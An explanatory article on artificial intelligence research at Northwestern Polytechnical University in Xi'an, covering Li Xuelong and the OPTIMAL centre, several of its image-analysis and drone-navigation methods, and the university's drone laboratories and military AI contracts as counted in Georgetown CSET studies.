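# Artificial intelligence research at Northwestern Polytechnical University: Li Xuelong and the OPTIMAL centre

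## The university, the OPTIMAL centre and Li Xuelong

Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU; many sources write NWPU) is a public science and engineering university in Xi'an, the capital of Shaanxi province in north-western China. It has about 28,000 students and 3,600 academic staff, and it built its reputation through work on aircraft, spacecraft and ships. It now also produces a lot of research in artificial intelligence, much of it about getting computers to interpret images. A good part of that work is connected to the computer scientist Li Xuelong and the research centre he headed, the Center for Optical Imagery Analysis and Learning (OPTIMAL).

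The university took its present form in 1957, when the Northwestern Engineering Institute and the Xi'an Aeronautics Institute merged. The engineering institute dated from 1938, when four engineering schools that had fled the Japanese invasion combined in Shaanxi. The aeronautics institute was formed in Nanjing in 1952 from three universities' aeronautics departments and moved to Xi'an in 1956. In 1970 NPU absorbed the aeronautical engineering department of a Harbin institute that had belonged to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The authorities broke up the institute as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

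NPU is one of seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology known as the Seven Sons of National Defence because they work closely with the defence sector. They are civilian universities, separate from the PLA's academies. Discussions of these universities often refer to military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian science and industry into military modernisation, and to dual-use research, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, a program that finds ships in satellite pictures can help a coastguard look for a missing trawler or a navy look for a target.

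OPTIMAL works mainly on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Its researchers rely on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of their images come from remote sensing, the observation of the ground or sea from satellites, aircraft or drones. To compare methods, researchers run the same test on benchmark datasets, which are published sets of labelled examples, such as aerial photographs tagged "harbour" or "forest".

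### Li Xuelong and the founding of OPTIMAL

The fullest dated record of Li's career is a CV on the website of the University of Science and Technology of China, where he took his first degree and his doctorate between 1994 and 2002. He then spent six years in Britain, first as a lecturer at the University of Ulster in 2003 and 2004, then at the University of London, where he won tenure in 2006 and rose to reader, a rank just below full professor. In 2009 he returned to China and moved to the Xi'an Institute of Optics and Precision Mechanics (XIOPM).

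The Xi'an Institute of Optics and Precision Mechanics (XIOPM) is in Xi'an, like NPU, but belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. It gives 1962 as its founding year and lists optical remote sensing and underwater optics among its fields. Li was on its staff until 2018. He became a deputy director in 2015 and head of a provincial key laboratory in his last year there.

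His connection with NPU started well before he left. On 20 June 2014 the university officially opened two research centres, one for nanomaterials and one for image analysis, with Li as chief scientist of the second. Lu and Ma (2014) reported the opening for China Daily in *University's new science centers to promote research*. The university's president, Wang Jinsong, told them that the image centre would work on data mining, visual information processing and multimedia applications. One purpose of both centres was to attract scientists to NPU. This fits Northwestern Polytechnical University's Chinese-language page *光学影像分析与学习中心*, which calls OPTIMAL the university's first university-level "special zone for talent", a label that Chinese institutions give to units with freer hiring rules.

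For four years, Li was chief scientist of a centre at one institution while, according to his CV, he was employed at another. The CV does not mention the 2014 appointment.

The centre's larger grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China funded work on hyperspectral images (which record many more narrow bands of colour at each point than the eye can separate), on combining many sources of data for public security, and on vision for driverless cars in bad weather. It also had a share in a science ministry programme on laser manufacturing. The university says the results are used in driverless vehicles, public safety, medical diagnosis and the monitoring of public opinion. The centre has also worked on subjects other than images, and three of the ten papers it presents as its best report experiments on human cooperation. One of these found that letting people punish each other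 weakened the advantage of playing with fixed neighbours.

### One name at two institutions

OPTIMAL, or at least its name, probably existed before NPU opened its centre. In a profile dated early June 2014, apparently about two weeks before the official opening at NPU, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2014) described Li as a full professor at XIOPM who "founded" OPTIMAL. The profile does not mention NPU. It could in principle have been written later than its date, but the latest fellowship it lists is one Li received in 2013, and it omits those he received in 2016.

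A former doctoral student's account is consistent with this. Ning, now an associate professor at another university in Xi'an, completed a doctorate at XIOPM in 2021 and thanks OPTIMAL, "led by Prof. Xuelong Li", for its influence. One of Ning's three supervisors was Yuan Yuan, whom NPU names as the current director of its own OPTIMAL. Another was Lu Xiaoqiang of XIOPM. Lu's publication list on the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences website includes papers written with Yuan and Li as early as 2011, three years before the NPU centre opened.

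NPU's research portal draws on the Scopus database of scholarly papers. Its profile of the NPU professor *王 琦* lists both NPU and XIOPM among the affiliations of several co-authors, including Li and Ning.

OPTIMAL was probably one team that formed around Li at XIOPM after 2009, expanded to NPU in 2014, and became based mainly there when he moved. These records do not establish whether the two institutions ever had a formal joint centre, or two centres that shared a name and a leader. A paper that lists "OPTIMAL" is therefore not necessarily an NPU paper. Prizes are also hard to attribute to one institution. The NPU centre lists among its honours a second prize in the 2016 State Natural Science Award, and Li's CV lists a second prize in the same award and year, when he was on XIOPM's staff.

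### From NPU to China Telecom

Li joined NPU as a professor in 2018. He was vice-chair of the university's academic committee and, from 2021, director of a key laboratory of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. He was still at NPU in October 2021, when the China Computer Federation (CCF) and the Association for Computing Machinery gave him their joint AI award. CCF's *李学龙* (2021) credits him with work on "learning from high-dimensional data", meaning data with very many measurements for each item, such as images.

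During these years the centre became the core of the School of Artificial Intelligence, Optics and Electronics (iOPEN), for which the university gives two starting dates. Its English page, *School of Artificial Intelligence, OPtics and ElectroNics (iOPEN)*, gives January 2020 and names OPTIMAL as the school's predecessor. The Chinese version gives January 2021 and describes OPTIMAL joining with teams in photonics, lasers and complex systems to form the school, then continuing within it with Yuan as director. The English text refers to "the past five years" since June 2014, which fits the earlier date. The university may have decided to form the school in one January and completed the merger by the next, but this is a guess. The Chinese version makes it clearer that iOPEN is broader than OPTIMAL, so figures for the school do not necessarily apply to the centre.

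Li left for the state-owned telephone company China Telecom in 2023. His CV lists his posts there as chief technology officer and chief scientist. He also directs TeleAI, an AI research institute the company unveiled in 2024. In July 2026 the institute won a prize at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for AI Flow, a transmission system that Li's team had developed. A Shanghai newspaper's report of the prize, in Eastmoney's *构建“端—边—云”一体化智能传输体系 智传网“网”住SAIL大奖* (2026), lists all three of his titles.

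AI Flow is a fair example of his current work. It turns a video into tokens, compact units that capture its content, and sends only those instead of the stream of bits an ordinary network carries. A model at the other end then rebuilds the picture. According to Xinhua's *人工智能+信息通信”如何赋能千行百业* (2026), a demonstration at the conference used 3 per cent of the original bandwidth with almost no visible loss. The viewer sees a reconstruction, which could matter if someone wanted to use the footage as evidence.

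In November 2026 TeleAI took the system to a security trade fair in Beijing, where it showed a terminal that sends high-definition surveillance video over satellite or short-wave radio from places without a network, such as offshore platforms and border patrol routes. The product's stated field is 临地安防, roughly "near-ground security". Li published an article under that title in 2022, while still at NPU, and he chairs a Shaanxi society for the subject. Sina's report on the fair, *中国电信人工智能研究院TeleAI进军安防市场* (2026), is also the latest evidence that he was chief technology officer of China Telecom Group and director of TeleAI, as of 4 November 2026.

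It is less clear whether he still holds any position at NPU. iOPEN has a faculty page for him, Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Xuelong Li, Professor*, but the page is undated, and his own CV lists the NPU job as ending in 2023. The page may be an honorary listing or just an old one. The co-author list on the research portal gives Li some twenty affiliations, including China Telecom, NPU and an "Institute of Navy Research of China", without dates or source papers. Databases of this kind compile such lists automatically from the addresses on papers, and they sometimes merge people who share a name. The naval entry is therefore a reason to look for the paper it came from, but not proof that Li worked there.

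### Papers, citations and rankings

iOPEN's own totals are large. In English the school claims more than 180 staff and students, over 40 research projects, and over 300 papers in five years, with more than 60,000 citations on Google Scholar.

The 60,000 citations can hardly all be to the 300 papers, since that would average 200 each and none of the papers was more than about five years old. Scinapse's *Xuelong Li*, a profile on a search engine for scholarly papers, lists 636 publications and 15,200 citations for Li's whole career, or about 24 per paper. The 60,000 probably includes citations to everything the school's members had ever written, wherever they were working at the time. The university's Chinese page about OPTIMAL claims far fewer citations, over ten thousand for "several hundred" papers. Part of the gap arises because Google Scholar includes theses, preprints and reports that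 stricter databases leave out, but that would not explain a factor of six.

Li's own output grew. In 2014 the Chinese Academy of Sciences credited him with more than 300 papers and 5,000 citations. The Scinapse figures, which date from after his move to China Telecom, are about twice as high for papers and three times as high for citations. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two different counts, and it covers one unusually prolific man, not the university.

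NPU's standing depends a good deal on what a ranking measures. In its third evaluation of university disciplines, from 2012, China's Ministry of Education ranked NPU first in the country in aeronautics and astronautics, third in weapons science, twelfth in computer science and twenty-fourth in optical engineering. The last two are the fields closest to OPTIMAL's, but the evaluation came before NPU had the centre. In more recent rankings of whole universities, NPU was twenty-fifth in China in the 2022 Shanghai Ranking and in the top 200 of the same compilers' world ranking in 2026. Engineering weighs heavily in such results, and neither is a good measure of NPU's work in AI.

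For AI, the choice that matters most is between journals and conferences. Computer scientists in many countries publish their best work at conferences, and CSRankings, a widely used league table, counts only papers at selected conferences and divides the credit among the authors. Li's circle has favoured journals. In 2014, more than 120 of Li's 300-odd papers were in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and more than 70 were in those of two commercial publishers. Lu Xiaoqiang likewise published 31 papers in IEEE journals as first or corresponding author at XIOPM, compared with just over ten at the leading conferences. CSRankings leaves out most of this work, so NPU should do better in tables that count all papers or all citations. These figures are good evidence of a large output, but none is a yearly series for AI at NPU, so they are little help in judging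 how fast it grew.

### Other AI groups at NPU

Outsiders tend to confuse the university's AI groups, partly because their names are similar. NPU has a School of Artificial Intelligence, separate from iOPEN, with its own website and nearly the same English name. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *College Profile* describes this school as based on NPU's strength in unmanned systems and as working with defence-industry groups on training and research. Neither description appears in the university's account of OPTIMAL, and they may not apply to iOPEN.

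The School of Automation is older and much larger than the centre. Northwestern Polytechnical University says in a brochure for applicants that the school has over 1,400 undergraduates, 725 master's students and 375 doctoral students. Its doctoral students alone are twice as numerous as iOPEN's reported staff and students combined. The school teaches navigation, guidance and pattern recognition, which is closely related to computer vision. Three of its degree programmes are officially designated priorities for national defence.

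It also produced some of the image research that readers may attribute to OPTIMAL. Cheng Gong and Han Junwei of the School of Automation created a much-used 2017 benchmark for classifying aerial photographs, with Lu Xiaoqiang as third author. Li is not an author, and the paper is linked to his circle through Lu, who was at the Academy's institute, XIOPM, rather than at NPU.

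## How the centre's image analysis methods work

OPTIMAL's researchers have mostly worked on automating tasks that people could do by eye if there were fewer images: identifying what kind of place a photograph shows, finding what has changed there since the previous photograph, and counting the people in it. The main papers on these tasks date from 2019 and 2020, and most of their authors worked at the centre. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory led a newer line of work, in which a drone follows directions given in words. Li and several other NPU researchers took part.

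### Naming the scene in an aerial photograph

*Scene classification with recurrent attention of VHR remote sensing images* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents ARCNet, a program that learns which parts of a picture matter when it chooses a label. This is useful because an aerial photograph of an airport, for example, may be mostly grass. Wang Qi and Liu Shaoteng were at NPU's OPTIMAL, and their co-author Jocelyn Chanussot was in Grenoble and Iceland. Li gave XIOPM as his address, although he had moved to NPU by the time the paper appeared.

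ARCNet starts with a convolutional neural network (CNN), a program that passes small filters over an image. Early filters respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns, such as a roof or the wing of an aircraft. The CNN, which has already learned from a larger collection of photographs, turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers. ARCNet then gives every cell a weight, with the 49 weights adding up to one, and mixes the descriptions in those proportions:

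x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₄₉f₄₉

Here f₁ is the description of the first cell and a₁ is its weight. If the cell with the runway has a weight of 0.6 and the rest share the other 0.4, the mixture mostly describes a runway. A second network, which retains information from earlier rounds, takes in the mixture, predicts the label and sets new weights for the next round. After 20 rounds, ARCNet adds up the predictions, counting the later ones more heavily.

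To test ARCNet, Wang and colleagues collected OPTIMAL-31, a dataset of 1,860 Google Earth pictures, 60 for each of 31 classes. They trained on 48 pictures per class and tested on the other 12. ARCNet labelled 92.7 per cent correctly, against 87.5 per cent for the same CNN retrained without the weighting, a difference of about 20 of the 372 test pictures. The choice of CNN mattered even more, since ARCNet scored only 85.8 per cent with an older one. On another dataset, increasing the rounds of looking from 3 to 20 raised accuracy only from 96.8 to 97.6 per cent.

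NPU's research portal lists 601 Scopus citations for the paper, but a later network has surpassed its results, reaching about 97 per cent on OPTIMAL-31. With scores this high and so few test pictures, the dataset is no longer much use for comparing good methods.

NWPU-RESISC45, a benchmark led by NPU's School of Automation, is better known and much larger than OPTIMAL-31. *RSI-CB* (2017), which introduced a rival dataset, reports that it has 31,500 pictures in 45 classes, about 17 times as many pictures as OPTIMAL-31. Researchers still test on NWPU-RESISC45. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) used it partly because so many others do. Accuracy of about 95 per cent is now possible on it too.

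### Finding what has changed between two satellite images

A hyperspectral image records light in many narrow bands, which often show a difference between two materials that look the same green to the eye or to a colour camera with its three broad bands. The satellite instrument Hyperion recorded 242 bands, each about 10 nanometres wide, for squares of ground 30 metres across.

*GETNET* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to mark the pixels that changed between pairs of Hyperion images of the same place. Wang Qi and Yuan Zhenghang, then a master's student, were at NPU's OPTIMAL, and their co-author Qian Du was at Mississippi State University. The paper lists Li at a centre of the same name at XIOPM.

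A 30-metre square often contains several materials. GETNET therefore begins by "unmixing" each pixel, which means estimating how much of each material it holds:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + error

In this formula, r is the spectrum the sensor recorded, x₁ is the spectrum of one pure material, and w₁ is that material's share of the pixel. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to one. Suppose a pixel on a lake shore is 80 per cent water and 20 per cent reeds in spring, and 60 per cent water and 40 per cent reeds in winter. A map with one label per pixel would show water both times, but the shares show the change. GETNET makes a second estimate with a formula that accounts for materials affecting each other's light.

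The method then compares every band on the first date with every band on the second, and does the same with the material shares. The results form a square grid for each pixel. Each entry is 1 − (r₁ − r₂)/r₂, which equals 1 when the two readings match and 0.5 when they are 0.3 and 0.2. The paper treats a higher value as a sign of greater similarity, but this holds only when the first reading is at least as high as the second. When the first reading is lower, the formula as printed gives a value above 1. A CNN then processes the grid like a small image and labels the pixel "changed" or "unchanged".

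The researchers used change vector analysis (CVA) instead of hand labelling to produce the network's training examples. CVA, a method from 1980, subtracts one spectrum from the other and measures the size of the difference. The researchers trained the network on the pixels where CVA gave the clearest results, and used a separate map of the real changes only to score its output.

| Scene | Accuracy, CVA (%) | Accuracy, GETNET (%) | Kappa, CVA | Kappa, GETNET |
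|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 95.23 | 97.83 | 0.886 | 0.957 |
| Countryside | 98.25 | 98.51 | 0.955 | 0.965 |
| Poyang lake | 96.93 | 98.56 | 0.809 | 0.911 |
| River | 95.29 | 95.14 | 0.797 | 0.754 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If nine pixels in ten have not changed, a program that labels every pixel "unchanged" is 90 per cent accurate, but its kappa is zero.

GETNET did better than CVA, the method that supplied its training examples, on three of the four scenes, though only slightly better on the countryside scene. On the river scene, which the team built for this paper, CVA alone scored higher on both measures. Wang and colleagues suggest that CVA's examples from that scene were too poor to train a deep network well. Unmixing raised accuracy on the river scene by less than 0.2 points and lowered kappa. All four scenes are in eastern China and come from one instrument,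 so they are limited evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere. The rival methods date from 2019 or earlier, so the table is not a current ranking.

### Counting people in a crowd

Of these projects, NWPU-Crowd is the most clearly OPTIMAL's own work, since Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020) all list NPU's School of Computer Science and OPTIMAL as their addresses in *NWPU-Crowd*. They gathered 5,109 photographs, some taken in Chinese cities and the rest from the internet, and marked 2,133,375 heads in them, which took about 3,000 hours. The most crowded photograph shows 20,033 people, and 351 photographs show none. The team chose many of these empty ones, including pictures of migrating animals, empty halls and the Terracotta Warriors, to fool counting programs.

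Counting people by detecting each one separately works badly in dense crowds. The smallest head in the dataset covers four pixels. A standard object detector found fewer than 4 per cent of the heads present, although 96 per cent of those it reported were correct.

Most of the programs in the study estimate a density map instead. To make the maps they learn from, the researchers replace each marked head with a soft spot 15 pixels wide, brightest in the middle. The brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, scaled so that the values in the spot add up to one. The middle pixel then gets about 0.011 and each corner about 0.0005, and all 225 values together make one person. Where two heads are close together, their spots overlap and the values add, so the pair still contributes two. The sum over the whole map is therefore the number of people:

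count = sum of all pixel values = 1 + 1 + … + 1 (one for each head)

A CNN learns to produce such a map from a new photograph, and adding up the map's pixel values gives the estimate. The network does not need to separate one blurred head from the next.

The usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimated count ŷ and the true count y over N images:

MAE = (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + |y₂ − ŷ₂| + … + |y_N − ŷ_N|) / N

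If a program estimates 12, 270 and 4,730 people in three photographs that actually show 0, 300 and 5,000, its errors are 12, 30 and 270. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of these, 104, and most of it comes from the densest picture.

That is close to the best result in 2020, an MAE of 105.4 on the test set. The program behind it learned directly from the marked points, without ready-made density maps. Another program that did use the maps scored 105.7. The leading program was off by an average of about 9 people in pictures with up to 100, and by nearly 3,400 in those with more than 5,000. In pictures with nobody in them, it counted 66 people on average.

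The dataset is still in use. *CrowdCue* (2026), a paper on counting with models that handle both images and text, uses it as one of four benchmarks. The answers for the 1,500 test images are secret so that nobody can tune a program to them, and researchers submit their estimates to a website for scoring. *CrowdCue* instead tested on the 500 validation images, whose answers are public. Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable. In 2020 the program with the lowest error on the validation images, 81.6, came fourth on the test images, with 110.0.

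### Directing a drone in words

In vision-language navigation, a drone receives an instruction and must find its own way using its camera. One instruction from a real flight begins, "Fly straight towards that campus-looking building with the red roof." The systems described here work from text, so a spoken instruction would first need transcribing.

The main difficulty used to be training data, because people had to fly simulated drones and then write descriptions of the routes. *OpenFly* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated most of this work. Of its 23 authors, 22 list the Shanghai laboratory, and five of those also list NPU. The other, Li Xuelong, lists only TeleAI. None lists OPTIMAL.

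The team's software takes a three-dimensional scene from a game engine, Google Earth or a reconstruction made from drone photographs. It identifies landmarks, picks a starting point and a target, and searches for a route that avoids obstacles. It then splits the route wherever the drone turns or changes height, and a commercial AI model, GPT-4o, writes an instruction for each piece and combines the instructions. The team used the software to produce 100,000 routes in 18 scenes. People who checked 3,000 of them found 91 per cent acceptable.

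The navigation model receives the instruction, the current camera image and a few earlier ones. It chooses one of six actions: forward, left, right, up, down or stop. Earlier images help it keep track of which part of the instruction it has reached, but too many would slow it down. Since drones tend to change course near landmarks, the model looks for images taken around changes of course and keeps the ones in which the landmark fills more than a quarter of the frame. This raised its success rate in familiar scenes from 16.6 per cent with evenly spaced images to 34.3 per cent.

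A flight counted as successful if the drone stopped within 20 metres of the target without a collision. In scenes missing from the training data, success fell to 22.6 per cent. The best competing method succeeded in 20.3 per cent of flights in familiar scenes and 14.7 per cent in new ones. Stopping was a large part of the problem, since the drone came within 20 metres of the target at some point in 56 per cent of flights in new scenes. In real outdoor tests, the drone succeeded in six of 23 tasks (26 per cent). The model ran on a separate computer that exchanged images and commands with the drone.

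The successor model, described in *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026), runs on the drone itself. It has one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and plans the next 12 points on the drone's path ten times a second. The paper comes from largely the same group. Liu Junli and Zhao Bin list both the Shanghai laboratory and NPU as affiliations, and Li is again at TeleAI.

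Two shortcuts make this possible on a small onboard computer. The first condenses the flight so far into short segments, each stored as its movements plus its first and last image, which more than halves the input. The second reduces the number of steps needed to produce a path. Models of this kind usually refine random numbers into a path over several steps, whereas OpenFlyV2 starts from one of four typical flight shapes, adjusts its length and curve, and refines it once. With a single refining step, the two shortcuts together raised success from 49.8 to 57.1 per cent. With two steps, the condensed flight history did better without the flight shapes, so the shapes mainly save computing time.

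Liu and colleagues report that, after further training by trial and error, the drone succeeded in 62.9 per cent of simulated flights in familiar scenes and 52.7 per cent in new ones. The best competing method, retrained on the same data, reached 38.9 and 36.7 per cent. These results cannot be compared directly with those of 2025, because the test routes are new and the drone now only has to stop within 25 metres. Even so, its lead over a competing method on the same routes is large, and its success rate falls less in new scenes than it did before.

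The real flights are better evidence of what the system can do. The drone, which had not been trained on real flight data, succeeded in 48 of 100 flights at four sites. Two of the sites had been reconstructed as training scenes, and the paper gives only the combined figure, so the success rate in wholly new places could be lower. As of October 2026, a drone of this kind still failed about half the time on routes with one or two landmarks.

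### Positive-incentive noise

Li's most general idea applies to any of these tasks. In *Positive-incentive Noise*, which he wrote alone while at iOPEN, Li (2022) argues that some of the noise engineers normally try to remove from data can make a task easier, depending on the task. For example, traffic noise spoils a recording of someone speaking, but it helps if the task is to work out when the recording was made, because rush hour is louder than midnight.

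The definition relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Li writes H(T) for the uncertainty of a task T, and H(T|ε) for the uncertainty that remains once the noise ε is known. The difference is their mutual information, the amount that the noise reveals about the task. Noise is "positive-incentive" when

MI(T, ε) = H(T) − H(T|ε) > 0

Suppose a recording is equally likely to come from rush hour or midnight. The uncertainty about the time is then one bit, as in a coin toss. If traffic is loud in 90 per cent of rush-hour recordings and 10 per cent of midnight ones, knowing whether it is loud reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the noise supplies about 0.53 bits of information. If the task were instead to identify the speaker, and the traffic were unrelated to who was talking, it would be what Li calls "pure noise", which supplies no information about the task.

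Li's experiments support a modest version of the claim. When he added random noise to a small share of the training pictures for an image classifier, accuracy rose, but it fell again when he added too much. Another experiment is less convincing. Li added columns of "noise" to small tables of data, and one classifier improved from 64.8 to 69.5 per cent on a dataset about cars. But the new columns were random combinations of the original data, reduced to plus or minus one. They gave a simple classifier new ways to divide the same information, which could explain the gain even if noise itself didn't help.

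The definition itself cannot identify harmful noise. Mutual information is never negative, so the formula can only separate useful noise from useless noise. Li acknowledges that too much positive-incentive noise does damage, but adds this as a separate assumption. *NoisyNN* (2023) builds on his idea and labels noise "harmful" when the uncertainty does not fall. This doesn't solve the problem, because noise that has no effect gets the same label as noise that ruins the picture.

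*Variational Positive-incentive Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper that Li co-wrote, describes a network trained to generate helpful noise for image classifiers. It points out another difficulty, which is that noise that depends only on the picture cannot add any information about the correct label. The generator therefore also receives the label during training. For a new picture, whose label is unknown, the program generates noise for every possible label in turn and picks the label that the classifier then rates most probable. The paper also concedes that an unrestricted generator can satisfy the formula in trivial ways, so the researchers let it choose only how strong the noise is at each pixel. The generated noise tended to blur distracting backgrounds, such as a flower behind a butterfly. This is a sensible result, but much of it may come from the label and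 the restrictions rather than from the general principle.

There is also no single way to calculate the uncertainty of a task. Li's paper uses the spread of plausible labels for a picture. *Data Augmentation of Contrastive Learning is Estimating Positive-incentive Noise* (2024), which covers learning from unlabelled data, bases the calculation on the program's own measure of error. *Rectified Noise* (2025), which applies the idea to programs that generate images, needed another definition. Until someone chooses a definition, the formula cannot predict which noise will help. Li listed the right kind and amount of noise as open questions.

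## The university's drone research and its military contracts

NPU's work for the armed forces is easiest to trace in the field of drones. In May 2025 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force, published a report on China's military drone industry. Its profile of the university covers a national laboratory, a research institute and a manufacturer that grew out of NPU. Contract records show that the military has also paid for work in other fields.

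### Drone laboratories and a drone maker

NPU built the national drone laboratory with the Air Force Engineering University, a PLA academy, and a design institute of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state-owned group that makes most of the country's military aircraft. The investment came to more than 300 million yuan (over $40 million). The partnership is more significant than the sum because it involves an aircraft designer and part of the air force directly in the research.

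The university opened its Unmanned System Research Institute in 2017. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the research institute has units for cognitive computing (programs that imitate human perception and reasoning) and for battlefield perception. On the research institute's English website, the university describes more academic plans, such as creating a new discipline, training specialists and holding an international conference on intelligent unmanned systems.

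Northwestern Polytechnical University's research portal lists 516 publications from the institute. Their main engineering topics include drones, underwater vehicles, path planning and hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Another is cooperative guidance, which means steering several missiles or drones so that they work together, often to reach a target at the same moment. The publications also cover wind turbines and wireless charging.

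A separate NPU centre studies strategy for unmanned systems. According to its staff page, Guo Hang, an associate researcher, works on autonomous drones and on attack and defence with hypersonic vehicles. Guo has led projects for "a certain military unit" and for two bodies listed only as JKW and ZF. The initials probably stand for the science commission and the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The Central Military Commission's joint staff has also recognised advisory studies that Guo worked on.

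Guo's project contracts total more than 139 million yuan, about $20 million. That is a lot for one researcher, but the total includes civilian grants, and the page does not give a breakdown.

In late 2023 the state-owned arms group NORINCO took a majority stake in Xi'an Aisheng, the drone maker that grew out of NPU. Aisheng's later sales to the PLA are therefore better counted as an arms company's business than as the university's. NPU may still have influence at Aisheng, since it could hold a minority stake and engineers at the two may still work together.

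### Thirty-three contracts

The best public count of NPU's military AI contracts comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. NPU won 33 of the contracts, more than any other of the Seven Sons. The seven universities won 114 between them, so NPU won about twice the average.

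The study's figures for some other suppliers help to put this in proportion.

| Supplier | Kind of organisation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes | National research academy | 92 |
| China Electronics Technology Group | State-owned defence group | 90 |
| NPU | Seven Sons university | 33 |
| iFlytek Digital | Company reporting no state ownership | 20 |
| Harbin Engineering University | Seven Sons university | 10 |
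| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Seven Sons university | 9 |

NPU is a large supplier for a single university, but it accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the notices. The Academy's total is hard to compare with NPU's because 44 of the Academy's affiliates bid for contracts.

McFaul and colleagues describe two of the NPU contracts. In November 2023 the university won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". In January 2024 it won close to $167,000 to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System".

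The first title reveals very little. Chinese military notices often use "a certain" in place of a name the buyer wants to withhold, as in another supplier's contract for a control simulator for "a certain type" of drone. In English, "model" could mean either a mathematical model or a model of equipment. The second title is more informative. "Multimodal" normally means that a system handles several kinds of input, such as images, speech and text, and the rest of the title suggests that people and software share the decisions. The system could be for a drone, a command post or something else.

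Some of the other universities' contract titles are much plainer. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to develop a model for reassigning tasks within a swarm of underwater drones that keeps its own formation. McFaul and colleagues conclude from such contracts that China's defence universities do applied work that directly supports the PLA, as well as basic research. The Harbin contract is good evidence for this. NPU's larger contract supports it mainly because of who the buyer is, since the title doesn't show what the algorithm does.

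The study gives no total value for NPU's contracts. Research institutions received an average of $161,438 per contract where the notice stated a price. At that rate, NPU's 33 contracts would be worth about $5.3 million. This estimate is rough, because of the two contracts whose values are known, the smaller is close to the average and the larger is more than four times as big. State-owned companies averaged $747,340 per contract, so universities' contracts tend to be small by comparison.

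Even if the true figure were twice the estimate, it would be far below the investment in the national drone laboratory. Guo's projects alone total nearly four times the estimate, although they include civilian money and may cover many more years. The public AI contracts are probably a small part of what NPU receives for defence work.

### How the researchers found and classified the notices

McFaul and colleagues used notices that announce the winner of a competition, naming up to three bidders, and notices that announce a purchase from a single supplier without competition. The buyer was usually the PLA but sometimes a state-owned defence company, so an "award notice" in the study does not always mean a contract with the armed forces.

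The researchers first searched the documents for a long list of Chinese terms, including "computer vision", "target recognition", "algorithm" and "unmanned". They then compared the project titles with two more lists, one of terms suggesting that a project involves AI and one of terms suggesting that it doesn't. Separately, they used a small OpenAI language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to classify each notice according to a written definition. If the word lists and the model gave the same result, the researchers accepted it. Otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

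This is a sensible way to sort thousands of documents, but the two tests are not fully independent. A fashionable word such as "intelligent" in the title of an ordinary project could make both tests misclassify it, and then no one would review it. The same model also extracted the winners and prices, and the researchers checked a sample of its output by hand.

Their definition of "AI-related" is broad. It excludes medical projects but covers anything that *may* involve AI-enabled systems, hardware that may carry them (including autonomous vehicles), and the collection or labelling of data. Some of NPU's 33 contracts could therefore be for drones or sensors with little machine learning in them.

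Where a winner's own website named a parent organisation, the researchers credited the contract to the parent. This reduced 439 names with at least two contracts each to 338 organisations. The number for NPU may therefore include contracts won by several parts of the university. Their account of NPU does not mention Xi'an Aisheng, and it is unclear whether any of the company's contracts are among the 33.

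The study's largest gap is classified work, because it covers only public notices. McFaul and colleagues say that it almost certainly understates what the military buys. NPU's lead over the other Seven Sons is therefore in public contracts, and a rival that did more classified work could be a bigger supplier overall but still rank below NPU.

Many notices also omit the price. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 state a value, for a total of $535.5 million. The price is missing from 36 per cent of research institutions' notices and just over 20 per cent of companies' notices.

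A set of notices from January to April 2023 is also missing, so the two years cannot be compared in full. From May to December, the number of notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent, although the study gives 16 per cent. These figures cover all suppliers together, and there are no yearly figures for NPU.

### What the PLA has been asking for

*China's Military AI Wish List*, a newer CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, the documents in which the PLA invites suppliers to bid. The study appeared in February 2026, but the requests date from the same two years as the award notices. It covers what the military wanted and does not identify suppliers, so it adds nothing to NPU's count.

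Research by Probasco and colleagues helps make sense of the January 2024 contract. They found many requests for software to support commanders' decisions. The PLA sees such software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. NPU's "decision control system" fits this interest, but nothing connects it to any particular request.

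Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues identified none for a major weapons system. They take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes. NPU's smaller contract would fit that interpretation, since $167,000 could pay for a prototype or a study but hardly for equipping a force.

Requests outnumbered award notices by more than three to one. Some requests must have failed or gone out twice, but the difference also suggests that many awards never became public. Outsiders can no longer check the requests, because the documents have disappeared from the web and the researchers withheld references to individual ones, which they considered too sensitive.

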